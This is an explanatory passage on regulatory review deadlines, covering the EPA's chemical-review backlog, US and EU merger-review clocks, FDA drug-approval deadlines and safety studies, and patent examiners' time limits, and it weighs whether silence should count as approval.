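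Things have not improved much since. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) puts the backlog of new-chemical filings at 571 on June 1, 2026, down from 584 in January. At that rate the EPA would need about eighteen years to clear it, although some of those filings are presumably recent and not yet late. The law firm expected the agency to keep missing deadlines for the rest of the year. The EPA was also late on requests for the low-volume exemption, which covers chemicals made in small quantities and has a thirty-day review. Exemption requests of all kinds make up more than half of annual applications, according to the EPA, so such delays affect many companies.

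### Why the reviews are late

One cause is a shortage of staff. The EPA's inspector general concluded this in 2023, according to Chemical Processing's *Inspector General Report Exposes EPA's Resource Shortfall in TSCA Review Process*. The official in charge of the program told GAO that the agency would keep struggling even though it had made new chemicals a priority for resources.

GAO also criticized the program's management in a second report, in January 2025. It concluded that the EPA needed a systematic way to assess the program's performance and that having one could make reviews faster. One manufacturer told GAO that it wasn't sure what to submit because the EPA's guidance dated from June 1997, according to Manufacturing Dive. Some companies asked for clearer timelines and more reviewers. Outdated guidance probably wastes time for both companies and the EPA, because a company that guesses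 wrong has to send more data later.

The 2016 law required the EPA to reach a decision on every filing, and its wording adds to the work. To let a chemical through without restrictions, the EPA must find that it is "not likely to present" an unreasonable risk. If the chemical "may present" such a risk, the agency has to restrict it. Engler (2026), a chemist who testified to the Senate, said that the EPA makes the "may present" finding whenever it sees anything above a low hazard to health or the environment. If he is right, the EPA may have to write a formal order even for a mildly irritating chemical that workers handle in sealed equipment.

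### The argument over reform

The chemical industry argues mainly that reviews take too long. In 2023 the American Chemistry Council, a trade group for more than 190 companies, claimed that the EPA had met its deadlines for 28 of 399 chemicals then in review, or 7 percent. The figure, reported in Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA’s New Chemicals Review Process*, comes from the council's own tracking tool, but it is consistent with GAO's finding. Delay can also harm health or the environment if the new chemical would replace a more dangerous one.

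Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), an advocacy group, told the same magazine that pressure to approve was the greater problem. It alleged that EPA managers had altered risk assessments to get chemicals onto the market, and it expected the inspector general to report on its clients' complaints. If the allegation is true, requiring the EPA to approve chemicals explicitly did not protect the quality of its reviews. A company that needs approval has a reason to press for a milder assessment, and a manager with a long backlog may be inclined to agree.

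House Republicans released a draft bill in January 2026 that would make it harder for the EPA to take extra time (Borst, 2026, *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms*). The bill has other provisions, according to Hill Heat (2026). When the EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it would have to consider how likely the harm is, based on the uses the manufacturer has identified. It would also have to give priority to reduced-risk chemicals and those needed for critical supply chains, and explain in writing why it missed any deadline. A written explanation is a much weaker penalty than silent approval. The risk test could matter more than the deadlines, because a chemical may be safe in the uses its maker lists and dangerous in others.

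Members of the two parties disagreed at a hearing that month about whether the draft would help or harm industry and public health, as Bloomberg Law's *Lawmakers, Witness Clash Over Draft Bill Revising Chemicals Law* (2026) reports. In February, a Senate committee released a narrower draft focused on new chemicals. It would also extend by twenty years the EPA's authority to charge manufacturers fees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026). The fees address the staff shortage more directly than any other proposal in the two drafts. The American Chemistry Council counts five congressional hearings on the law since January 2025 and three bills before Congress.

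### Errors under each default

When a regulator runs out of time, a silence-means-consent rule lets a product go on sale before anyone has finished checking it, while an affirmative-approval rule keeps the product off the market even if it is good. Kelsey's colleagues feared the first error enough to check every application on day 59. Any chemical in the EPA's backlog could be an example of the second.

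Under the pre-2016 law, if the EPA didn't finish reviewing a chemical in time, the company could start making it, and auditors had no overdue decision to find. Since 2016, every late review has remained on record. GAO's figures show that the EPA is slow, but they can't show whether the old system was better, because any harm from the chemicals it let through would have appeared years later as illness or pollution and might never have been traced to them. The figures also don't show how many late reviews ended in restrictions that a ninety-day review would have missed, so it is hard to tell how much the delays have improved safety.

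The errors also draw different amounts of political attention. Photographs of children with missing limbs helped pass the 1962 law within months, after Kefauver's bill had stalled for years. An American with epilepsy who spent six years without valproate would probably never have known the drug existed. With chemicals, companies waiting for a decision know what the delay costs them and have a trade association to complain for them, while people who might be harmed by a badly reviewed chemical can't yet know who they are.

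## How do merger-review clocks work, and how do the parties bargain around them?

Congress ended silent approval for new drugs and new chemicals but still allows it for mergers. Until 1976, American companies could merge without telling the government, which had to sue afterward if it objected. By then the businesses might already have combined. Supporters of a waiting period compared separating them to "trying to unscramble an omelet", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026). The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 made companies that plan a large merger notify the government and wait. The wait is nominally thirty days, but it usually lasts most of a year for the deals that worry the government most, often with the companies' agreement.

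### From filing to court

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ) enforce US merger law. For most deals above a set value ($126.4 million in 2025), the buyer and the seller must each send both agencies a form describing the deal, their businesses and their industry. They must then wait 30 days before closing, or 15 for a bankruptcy sale or a cash tender offer, in which the buyer offers shareholders cash for their shares.

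The buyer also can't start running the other company during the wait. In 2025 the FTC accused three oil companies of breaking this rule because one of them, EP Energy, had let its buyers take over much of its daily business before the deal closed. The companies agreed to pay $5.6 million.

During the thirty days, the agencies decide which deals to investigate and which agency will handle each one. The FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* counts 2,006 reported deals, of which 1,944 were eligible for a closer look. The agencies opened initial investigations into 9.7 percent of these. They issued second requests in 41 deals, or 2.1 percent. A second request is a demand for more documents and data that keeps the companies waiting until they have answered it. The share of deals receiving one has stayed between 1.6 and 3.0 percent for ten years. Very large deals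 are much more likely to receive one, as four of the 19 worth over $10 billion did.

Companies answering a second request may have to deal with five or ten million records even after software has filtered them, according to Reuters' *Comply with Care* (2025), and their lawyers try to finish in 60 to 90 days. Once both companies have "substantially complied", the agency has another 30 days, or 10 for a cash tender offer, to decide whether to sue.

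In August 2025, the FTC asked a federal court for an injunction to stop Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve. They were the only two companies running clinical trials of a device for a potentially fatal heart condition. The judge blocked the purchase after a hearing of several days, and the companies abandoned the deal. The FTC lost a similar case that year over the purchase of Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices, but the lawsuit prompted the buyer to sell part of a competing business.

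Few disputed mergers are fought in court. The agencies acted against 18 deals in fiscal 2025, and only five of those actions began with a contested lawsuit. In the other 13, the companies settled, changed the deal or dropped it.

### How the parties get more time

Major US merger investigations that ended in the first half of 2026 lasted an average of 9.9 months, according to *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026), a merger-review tracker from the law firm Dechert. *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026), from the law firm Akin, also counts investigations that ended without an agency announcement. It reports an average of 9.1 months, down from a peak of 13.1 in the third quarter of 2025. Before 2015, the average was regularly under eight months. Both firms include the time between a deal's announcement and its filing, so the agencies aren't responsible for the whole duration.

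No single waiting period in the statute is longer than thirty days. Most of the rest of a review is spent on answering the second request and on extensions that the companies grant. An agency that still has doubts when its time runs out may issue a second request or sue, so companies often prefer to give it another month in the hope of persuading it.

The simplest extension is to withdraw the filing and submit it again. FTC rules let the buyer do this once without paying a second fee, if it refiles within two business days. The agency gets a fresh thirty days, and the companies get another chance to avoid a second request. (A federal appeals court rejected a similar maneuver with water permits in 2019.)

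After a second request, the two sides usually negotiate a timing agreement. The companies promise not to close for some time after they comply, and the agency makes their job easier, for example by searching fewer employees' files. DOJ published a new model agreement in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Revives Expedited Second Request Review* describes its terms:

- The companies wait at least 60 days after complying, instead of the statute's 30. The previous model required 90.
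- If DOJ sues, they don't close until ten days after the final judgment, so DOJ doesn't need an emergency order to hold the deal.
- They give up the argument that DOJ has already had a long investigation and should get less evidence in court.

DOJ cut the 90 days to 60 because the negotiations had become so burdensome, according to Morrison Foerster, that more companies were complying without any agreement, which left the agency 30 days to read millions of documents. The statutory clock applies when the two sides fail to agree, so it affects how much each can demand. If Congress shortened it, the agencies would probably have to offer more in return for extra time.

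The new model also has an optional fast track, in which the companies first hand over the documents most likely to resolve the case. DOJ then decides within 35 days whether to close the investigation, narrow it or demand everything. The 35 days start only once both companies have certified that this first batch is complete, and the model sets no deadline for certifying. DOJ's *Justice Department Resumes Targeted HSR Merger Review Process* presents the change as a return to the department's historical practice and says DOJ will still require full compliance where it needs more information.

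Companies can also use the clock as a threat, because the agency's last thirty days begin when they certify that they have complied, and they choose when to do that. The agency can respond that the answer isn't substantially complete, so the thirty days haven't started. *After Responding to the Second Request*, a chapter in a manual for merger lawyers, treats the timing of certification and the arguments over compliance as serious tactical issues. According to Reuters, agency staff generally forgive small lapses. They are less forgiving of false statements. DOJ accused the home-health company Amedisys of falsely certifying that it had answered in full, and Amedisys paid $1.1 million.

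Bad information can also undermine the first thirty days of review, when the agencies depend almost entirely on what the companies send. DOJ sued the investment firm KKR in January 2025, alleging that it had altered some documents in its merger filings, withheld others, and sometimes failed to file at all. The proposed penalty is $250 million (Robinson, 2026, *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260*).

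### One deal, from March to December

Cintas and UniFirst both rent out and launder work uniforms. On March 11, 2026, Cintas agreed to buy its rival for $5.5 billion and expected to close the deal in the second half of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Cintas to Buy Uniform Maker UniFirst in $5.5 Billion Deal* (2026).

Perlman (2026) reported on May 12 that Cintas was giving the FTC more time to review its $5.5 billion deal with UniFirst. Both companies received second requests on June 11, according to a securities filing on Boardroom Alpha. The gap of exactly thirty days suggests that Cintas had withdrawn and resubmitted its filing. If so, the extra month didn't achieve its purpose of avoiding second requests.

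The companies took until about the beginning of October to certify that they had complied. Under the statute alone, they could have closed about a month later, but they still hadn't when the FTC sued on December 2. A timing agreement would explain the extra month.

Six states and the District of Columbia joined the suit, according to secwatch.observer's *FTC and state AGs sue to block Cintas-UniFirst merger* (2026), and Canada's Competition Bureau is trying to stop the deal in Canada. The companies intend to defend the deal. *New York joins lawsuit to block Cintas’ $5 billion purchase of UniFirst* (2026) reports that they have agreed to keep their assets separate while the US court considers the case.

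The lawsuit came 266 days, or nearly nine months, after the signing. The statutory waiting periods would account for only about 90 of those days, even with a refiling. Dechert advises companies that want to be able to fight an agency in court to allow another six to twelve months. On that estimate, Cintas couldn't complete the purchase until June 2027 at the earliest, about fifteen months after signing.

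### Why expiry is not clearance

The US agencies can still sue after the waiting period ends, so companies that announce its expiry may seem to have more legal certainty than they do. For example, Paramount Skydance made a cash tender offer for Warner Bros. Discovery while Warner already had a deal with Netflix. DOJ sent a second request on December 23, 2025. Bloomberg's *Paramount Seeks Quick Antitrust Review of Warner Bros. Bid* (2026) reports that Paramount hurried to answer because its answer would start a ten-day clock, and a quick result would make its bid look safer than Netflix's. *Paramount Skydance Says DOJ Waiting Period Has Expired* (Curcio 2026) reports that the ten days ended on February 19.

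The next day Paramount announced that there was "no statutory impediment" in the US to closing. Bloomberg's *Paramount Says Regulatory Waiting Period for Warner Bid Ends* (2026) pointed out that the end of the waiting period doesn't mean regulators accept a deal. DOJ kept investigating for almost four more months before closing the case on June 12. Its *Statement of the Department of Justice Antitrust Division on the Closing* (2026) concluded that the merger was unlikely to harm competition or consumers. A group of states then sued and later settled.

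Paramount's claim was accurate, but it did not mean that DOJ had approved the deal. DOJ can still sue after the waiting period ends. In 2023 it sued to block JetBlue's purchase of Spirit, another airline, months after the period had ended, according to Aaj TV's *US antitrust waiting period ends for Paramount’s $108bn WBD bid* (2026).

The FTC relied openly on this power in 2021, when reported deals more than doubled in a year, from 1,637 to 3,520. That August Holly Vedova, who ran its competition bureau, announced in *Adjusting Merger Review to Deal with the Surge in Merger Filings* that the agency was sending form letters to companies whose deals it couldn't fully investigate in time. The agency wrote that its investigation was still open and that it might later find the deal unlawful, so companies that closed anyway did so at their own risk.

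In the letters, the FTC warned companies that it could challenge their mergers after closing, a power it had always had. The Congressional Research Service calls such challenges rare. The letters didn't extend the waiting period or prevent anyone from closing, but a letter might still worry a lender or make a buyer slower to combine the two businesses, which would leave them easier to separate. Following up would take staff time, though, and the FTC was sending the letters because it didn't have enough.

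Second requests rose from 48 to 66 during the surge, but their share of eligible deals fell from 3.0 to 1.9 percent, and then to 1.6 percent in fiscal 2022. Reviewers may have missed some harmful deals, or most of the additional deals may have been harmless.

The agencies can also grant early termination, which lets the companies close before the waiting period ends. In fiscal 2019 they granted 1,107 of 1,507 requests. They suspended early termination in February 2021 and granted none of the 780 requests in fiscal 2023, so even companies with an obviously harmless deal had to wait the full thirty days. Early termination returned in 2025, though Dechert's *DAMITT Q1 2026* finds it much less common than before the suspension.

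Long investigations also often end without a public statement. The agencies issued 59 second requests in fiscal 2024 and, according to Akin, put out press releases about only 16 of them. Outsiders often can't tell whether the agency decided a deal was harmless, thought it would lose in court, or ran out of time.

### Europe's clock starts late

In the European Union, the first phase of a merger review lasts 25 working days, or 35 if the companies offer a remedy, such as selling a factory, or a member state asks to take over the case. Under the EU Merger Regulation, the in-depth inquiry that can follow lasts 90 working days but can be extended to 125.

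The European Commission loses more by missing a deadline than the US agencies do, because the deal is then cleared under Article 10(6) of the regulation and the Commission generally can't return to it later. But the Commission is in a stronger position before the deadline, since it can prohibit a merger by its own decision, and the companies have to go to court if they want to overturn it.

This gives the Commission a strong reason to learn about a deal before the clock starts. It can press companies for information early because it decides whether a notification is complete enough to start the clock. Companies therefore spend months sending drafts and answering questions before they formally file. If they refused, the Commission might reject the filing as incomplete, or open an in-depth inquiry because it still had questions on day 25.

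In spring 2026, the Commission cleared Carlyle's purchase of BASF Coatings and Holcim's purchase of Xella within the 35-working-day limit. The companies had signed in October 2025 and filed in April, so the whole process took about 7.8 months, including seven weeks of official review. For the in-depth cases pending in autumn 2021, the average time from announcement to filing alone was more than ten months, according to Dechert's *DAMITT Q3 2021*.

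| Review | Limit in the law | Average length, from announcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, major investigation | 30 days, and 30 more after the companies comply | 9.9 months (first half of 2026) |
| EU, first phase with remedies | 35 working days, or seven weeks | 11.9 months (2025) |
| EU, in-depth inquiry | 25 working days and then 90, or 23 weeks, before extensions | 17.5 months (January to September 2023) |

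The averages come from Dechert's tracker, the last one from its *DAMITT Q3 2023* edition. In that edition, Dechert also reports that companies in Europe had gone back to withdrawing and refiling, and asks whether the first phase is long enough for deals that need a remedy. Simple deals move much faster. Across the countries in A&O Shearman's *Fast or slow lane?*, first-phase clearances without conditions took an average of 18 working days in 2025.

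Both systems have short deadlines on paper, but difficult cases take far longer. Much of the extra time comes after the filing in the US and before it in Europe. Companies mostly accept the delay because a regulator with unanswered questions is dangerous to them. A regulator that had to go to court with little chance of winning would find it harder to get this cooperation.

### Deals that nobody has to report

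A law passed in 2000 made it possible to see what happens when companies don't have to notify the agencies. It raised the minimum size for a reportable deal from $15 million to $50 million, starting in February 2001, and the number of filings fell by well over half. The ban on anticompetitive mergers still covered the smaller deals, and the agencies could still sue over them, but they no longer received advance notice.

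In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann compared deals that the change newly exempted with larger ones that companies still had to report. He also separated mergers between likely competitors, meaning companies in the same narrow industry, from other mergers. If the economy alone had caused the shifts after 2001, they should have been similar for both sizes of deal.

After smaller mergers became exempt from reporting, investigations of them fell almost to zero, while the agencies went on investigating larger ones. Mergers between competitors rose sharply among the exempt deals compared with the reportable ones. Companies seem to have noticed that the agencies rarely investigated exempt deals and bought more of their rivals.

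The study counted such mergers but didn't measure what happened to prices, and some of the mergers may have been harmless or even useful. Companies in the same industry category don't always compete, especially if they serve different towns. But the comparison with larger deals makes it hard to attribute the rise to a general merger boom.

Wollmann's result suggests that a power to act later does little if the regulator doesn't know what to look for. It also suggests that advance notice deters some deals, even though the agencies issue second requests for only about one in fifty. The study can't be used to estimate how many bad deals get through when a clock runs out, because a deal that an agency never heard about differs from one it received but never properly read. In the second case, the companies had to plan for the possibility that somebody would read the filing. For AI, the study is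 an argument for requiring notice of an expansion decision even where the regulator will rarely object, and for being careful about exempting small ones.

The Congressional Research Service puts reportable deals at around 15 to 20 percent of US deal activity. Companies can also arrange a transaction so that it isn't formally an acquisition, for instance by hiring another company's key employees and licensing its technology. In March 2026 the agencies asked the public whether the filing rules should cover such arrangements.

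### The fight over the filing form

A regulator that can't get more time can ask for more information at the start. The FTC did this with a new filing form that took effect on February 10, 2025, which required information about supply relationships, products in development, earlier acquisitions and the people who would influence the merged company. The FTC estimated that the form would raise the average preparation time from 37 hours to 68, compared with 144 under its original proposal. Two commissioners who had criticized that proposal voted for the shorter version and welcomed the accompanying agreement to bring back early termination.

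Business groups sued, and on February 12, 2026, a federal court in Texas struck down the new form. The judge read the statute as requiring the FTC to show that the form's benefits reasonably outweighed its costs, which the government had put at about $139 million a year. The FTC had not named any illegal merger in the old form's 46 years that the new one would have prevented. The judge also noted that 92 percent of reported deals lead to no investigation, so every company would pay for an improvement that could help with at most 8 percent of deals.

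The demand for an example of an illegal merger that got past the old form seems reasonable, but it is hard to meet because the agencies probably never investigated such a merger. Still, they can sue over completed mergers, and after 46 years one might expect them to have found at least one that better information would have stopped.

In March an appeals court refused to keep the new form in force during the FTC's appeal, so companies are filing under the old rules again, although they may still use the new form. In May the FTC asked to pause the appeal while it considered a replacement, which it hoped to propose by the end of the year, according to DLA Piper's *Pre-2025 HSR rules to stay in place for now* (2026).

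The other option is a longer wait. A 2022 bill would have extended the first period from 30 days to 120, except for tender offers. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, also supported an extension, arguing that Congress chose 30 days when deals were fewer and simpler. But a longer wait would delay every reported deal, including the nine in ten that the agencies never investigate, unless the agencies used early termination much more than they do now.

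## Do deadlines lead regulators to make worse decisions?

The merger agencies usually negotiate extra time, so merger cases are a poor guide to what regulators do when time runs out. Drug approvals are a better guide because the FDA records the day it approves each drug, and later warnings and withdrawals give researchers a rough measure of how good the decision was.

The FDA's deadlines for reviewing drugs are targets, so a drug is not automatically approved when a reviewer misses one. Reviewers still hurry to meet them, and researchers have argued since 2008 about whether this harms patients.

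### Why the FDA cares about a target

In 1991 the FDA took an average of 33 months to review a new drug, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. Drug companies now pay fees that the FDA spends on reviewers, and in return the agency aims to finish 90 percent of its reviews on time. It has six months to review a priority drug, one that treats a condition with no satisfactory therapy or clearly improves on existing drugs. The deadline for other drugs was twelve months at first and has been ten since 1997.

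No law requires the FDA to meet these deadlines, but Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that if the agency missed too many, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for its staff. The EPA, which risks only a refund of the applicant's fee, misses most of its deadlines for new chemicals. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, which covers rulemaking, distinguishes between nonbinding time frames, hard deadlines, and deadlines with penalties. The FDA's targets look nonbinding, but the possible loss of fees acts as a penalty.

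The FDA's reputation is also at stake. Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who led much of this research, says in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) that investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in as a deadline approaches. Everyone can see at once that a decision is late, while the harm from a hasty one may take years to emerge.

### Approvals bunch before the deadline

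Carpenter and his colleagues examined 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely the agency was to approve a drug that was still pending.

For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in month six as in month four, and about twelve times as likely as in month eight. Before the deadlines existed, approval was less likely in month six than in month four or month eight.

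The peak also moved when the deadline changed. Decisions on other drugs bunched at month twelve under a twelve-month deadline, then at month ten after Congress shortened the deadline to ten months. It is hard to see what else could have caused the shift, although the decline after month ten was too small to be statistically significant.

The decline makes sense because a late review can no longer count toward the 90 percent target, so the FDA has less reason to finish it quickly. A target deadline can therefore speed up most applications but slow down the ones that miss it.

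### Were the last-minute approvals less safe?

Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* lists some of these drugs, including Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and Rezulin, a diabetes drug withdrawn in 2000 because of liver problems.

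The 2012 study by Carpenter and different colleagues covers a longer period. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at any other point. The main sample was 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007.

| Later event | Odds ratio for drugs approved just before the deadline | Approximate 95 percent range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New black-box warning, the strictest kind on a drug's label | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
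| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Maker stops selling one or more dosage forms | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The ranges follow from the study's standard errors. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The last-minute approvals also had more safety alerts.

Drugs whose reviews last until the final weeks before a deadline may be riskier to begin with. To account for this, the researchers controlled for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same condition, and the company's experience. They also repeated the analysis on pairs of similar drugs. The researchers acknowledge that these methods can't rule out differences that reviewers noticed but the data don't record.

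They suspect that the damage happens at the end of the review, when the FDA settles the label's wording and consults its outside advisers. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of a rush to finalize labels. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs from before 1992. If this explanation is right, the mistake would usually be a useful drug with the wrong dose on the label, or without a warning about who shouldn't take it, rather than a drug that the FDA should have refused.

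### The FDA's reply

Janet Woodcock, then head of the FDA's drug center, responded to the 2008 study by saying that the agency doesn't approve a drug before it is ready and can always refuse. FDA economists disputed the data. According to CTV News, the Harvard researchers rechecked their statistics and stood by their findings.

The economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also replied to the 2012 study. In their comment, *Time Enough for Safety*, they write that the data contained several clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. When they corrected the errors and added plausible controls, the relationship between deadlines and later safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

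Few drugs are ever withdrawn for safety reasons, so the range around the withdrawal estimate is huge. Reclassifying a handful of drugs can change the odds ratio a great deal, which would explain how two competent groups could study much the same drugs and disagree. Both also had something to defend, since the economists worked for the agency under criticism and Carpenter had already published the finding. The bunching is well established. The harm to safety is plausible but unproven, and the estimate of 6.92 is too imprecise to measure its size.

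*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues at or close to the FDA, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. This is sometimes taken as evidence that the deadlines did no harm, but the law also provided money, and the drug center's staff more than doubled between 1981 and 2005. Extra reviewers could have made most decisions better while the deadline made the last-minute ones worse, leaving the average unchanged.

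Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors*, found that priority drugs, and drugs that already had a boxed warning at approval, were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Other easily counted facts from the review generally didn't predict these problems. The researchers conclude that the problems may not be detectable before a drug goes on sale. If so, a few more weeks of review wouldn't help much, although a careful reader may notice things in an application that are hard to count.

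### The December rush

Regulators also hurry when no rule requires it. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) looked at drug approvals since 1980 in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. If regulators approved drugs evenly through the year, about 8 percent of approvals would come in December. The actual share was 15 percent in the US and 21 percent elsewhere. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month.

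Holidays explain this better than the user-fee deadlines or the FDA's reporting year. The deadlines run from the date of each application and the reporting year ends in September, so neither can account for it. Approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the US but not in other countries, and before the Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the US or Europe. The researchers think that officials everywhere like to finish pending work before a break.

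Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved in other months of the same year. In this strict comparison, the American estimate is statistically weak and the European one is stronger. The gap was wider in years when regulators left more approvals until December. Since widely used drugs generate more reports, the researchers checked the American figures against measures of each drug's use, and the pattern held. December drugs were no more novel than others, and there was no sign that companies timed their applications to come due in December.

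The researchers estimate from these figures that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the US and Europe. The low figure starts with 77 December approvals a year and about 1,200 reports of adverse effects for a typical drug. Twenty percent more reports means roughly 18,500 extra, and about 7.6 percent of American reports involve a death, which gives about 1,400 deaths. The estimate is weak because the reports record only suspected adverse effects. Some of those patients would have died anyway, and many deaths that drugs did cause are never reported. The estimate therefore shows little more than that the harm could be large.

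As remedies, Cohen and colleagues suggest that a regulator could cap each month's approvals at twice the recent average, or hold drugs approved just before a break and review them again in January.

### What patients gained from speed

By 2001 the average review took 19 months, 14 fewer than in 1991. That is longer than the 10-month target, presumably because the FDA can meet a deadline by sending an application back, which starts another round. A drug that prevents 1,000 deaths a year would save almost 1,200 more people if it arrived 14 months sooner. Two such drugs would outweigh the lowest estimate of a year's harm from December approvals.

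The fourteen months can't all be attributed to the deadlines, because the fees also paid for the extra reviewers. Speed also depends on how the work is organized. Tabarrok's *An FDA Report Card* studied nearly 200 products launched between 2004 and 2012 and found that performance varied widely among the FDA's twelve review divisions. All twelve had the same user-fee targets, though some may have had harder drugs to review.

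Carpenter and his colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm overall. Cohen and colleagues note that if regulators are generally too cautious, a laxer review could leave patients better off despite more adverse effects. The Mercatus Center, a research center usually skeptical of regulation, argues more generally that strict standards deprive patients of helpful treatments now and discourage companies from developing new ones.

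But a deadline's benefit and its suspected harm come from different parts of the review. Patients gain when a drug no longer waits in a queue for a year. The suspected harm comes from the final weeks, when a reviewer approves a drug in late December that could have waited until late January. A one-month delay would harm those patients much less than waiting fourteen months did, and it might be enough time to get the label right. Even if reviews were too slow overall, that wouldn't justify relaxing them only at the end of the year.

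### Patent examiners and the easier answer

The drug studies include only drugs that the FDA approved. They can suggest that hurried approvals are worse, but they can't show whether hurry leads to more approvals, which is a question that matters for silent approval. Refusals may also bunch before deadlines. To find out whether a shortage of time changes the decision, researchers need data on both failed and successful applications. The US Patent Office has records of both, covering more than a million applications.

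An examiner at the Patent Office spends an average of nineteen hours on an application. In that time she reads it, searches earlier patents and publications, writes up her objections, and deals with the applicant's replies. The law presumes that the invention deserves a patent, so she must grant one unless she can state a proper reason to refuse. Granting a patent requires essentially no justification, but refusing one can take a lot of work, especially if she objects that the invention was obvious. She then usually has to draw on several earlier documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them.

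Frakes and Wasserman's *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* tested what happens when examiners get less time, using the patent office's promotion rules as a near-experiment. Each step up the federal pay scale cuts an examiner's time per application by about 10 to 15 percent, on the assumption that experienced examiners work faster. An examiner at grade GS-14 gets about half as long as one at GS-7.

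| Pay grade | Hours for an application on artificial intelligence | Hours for one on compound tools | Change in grant rate since GS-7, in percentage points | The same, allowing for years of experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | +3.8 | +2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | +7.7 | +3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | +11.5 | +4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | +14.8 | +6.6 |
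| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | +16.8 | +8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | +18.6 | +10.3 |

The changes in grant rate cover all fields together, and examiners granted 68 percent of applications overall.

Frakes and Wasserman compared the same examiners before and after promotion, because senior examiners might grant more patents than junior ones simply because the office promotes people who were generous to begin with. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so a promoted examiner doesn't start getting better inventions. Examiners also reach each grade after different numbers of years, so the researchers could separate the effect of promotion from that of experience. Allowing for experience roughly halves the final increase but doesn't remove it.

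The grant rate was already rising with promotion at the lower grades, where a senior colleague still had to review every decision, so lighter supervision doesn't seem to explain the whole increase. It could also make examiners more generous at the higher grades, since they gain the right to sign some decisions alone partway through GS-13 and all of them at GS-14.

Frakes and Wasserman also found signs that the extra patents were weak. After a promotion, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and objected less often that an invention was obvious. The inventions they approved were also less likely to get patents from the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar standards and spend more on each application. This makes it unlikely that junior examiners had simply been too strict. One junior examiner interviewed for a 2010 report to the Patent Office said, "I'm essentially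 fighting for my life," and other examiners described the same pressure.

In a later proposal for The Hamilton Project (2023), Frakes and Wasserman recommend giving examiners, particularly senior ones, more time per application. They would also limit repeat applications and abolish the fee the office collects when it issues a patent, because that fee gives the office a reason to grant patents when it is short of money.

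### From target deadlines to silent approval

Research on deadlines at other agencies is thin. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, observed that legal scholars had studied almost every way of controlling an agency except controlling when it acts. In 2012, Carpenter and his colleagues knew of no study but their own that tested how deadlines affect policy results. So any conclusion about silent approval must rest mainly on evidence from drug and patent reviews, and neither is a pure case of it.

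A drug stays off the market until someone at the FDA approves it. Reviewers who run out of time can miss the deadline, or they can send the application back with questions, which meets the target but leaves the company with the work. This kind of deadline can cause mistakes by making reviewers decide too fast. A silence-means-consent rule can also cause mistakes by approving applications that nobody has decided on. The drug studies don't measure mistakes from automatic approval, so they probably understate the risk of such a rule for a regulator with the same workload.

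They could also overstate part of it. An FDA reviewer has to put the agency's name to a hurried approval to meet the target. Under silent approval, a reviewer with doubts doesn't have to sign anything and can keep reading after the deadline, which may help if the regulator can step in later.

The patent system is closer to a silence-means-consent rule, because a shortage of time there tends to end in permission. But a patent examiner must at least open the file and issue a decision, while an application can pass a silence-means-consent deadline unread. The Patent Office also responds to the shortage by giving every application fewer hours. A regulator with a silence-means-consent deadline might instead study the worrying applications properly and let the rest through, as the merger agencies do. That would be a better use of scarce time if the regulator can tell from a quick look which applications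 are worrying.

In both cases, time pressure seems to favor whichever answer takes less work. For a patent examiner, that is granting the patent. At the FDA before 1962, it was often saying no, because a letter about missing material was enough to hold up an application. Under a silence-means-consent rule, a regulator that can block applications this easily may refuse some needlessly, while one that must prove harm is in much the same position as the examiner with half the hours. The increase of 10 to 19 percentage points in patent grants suggests that the second kind of regulator would err toward approval, but it can't be used to predict the size of the effect at another agency, where the applications, staff and deadline would all be different.

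A silence-means-consent rule might also change when applicants file. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that drug companies aimed for a December review, but those companies needed explicit approval. If silence counted as consent, a company with a weak application would have more reason to file when the regulator was busiest, or a few weeks before a long holiday.

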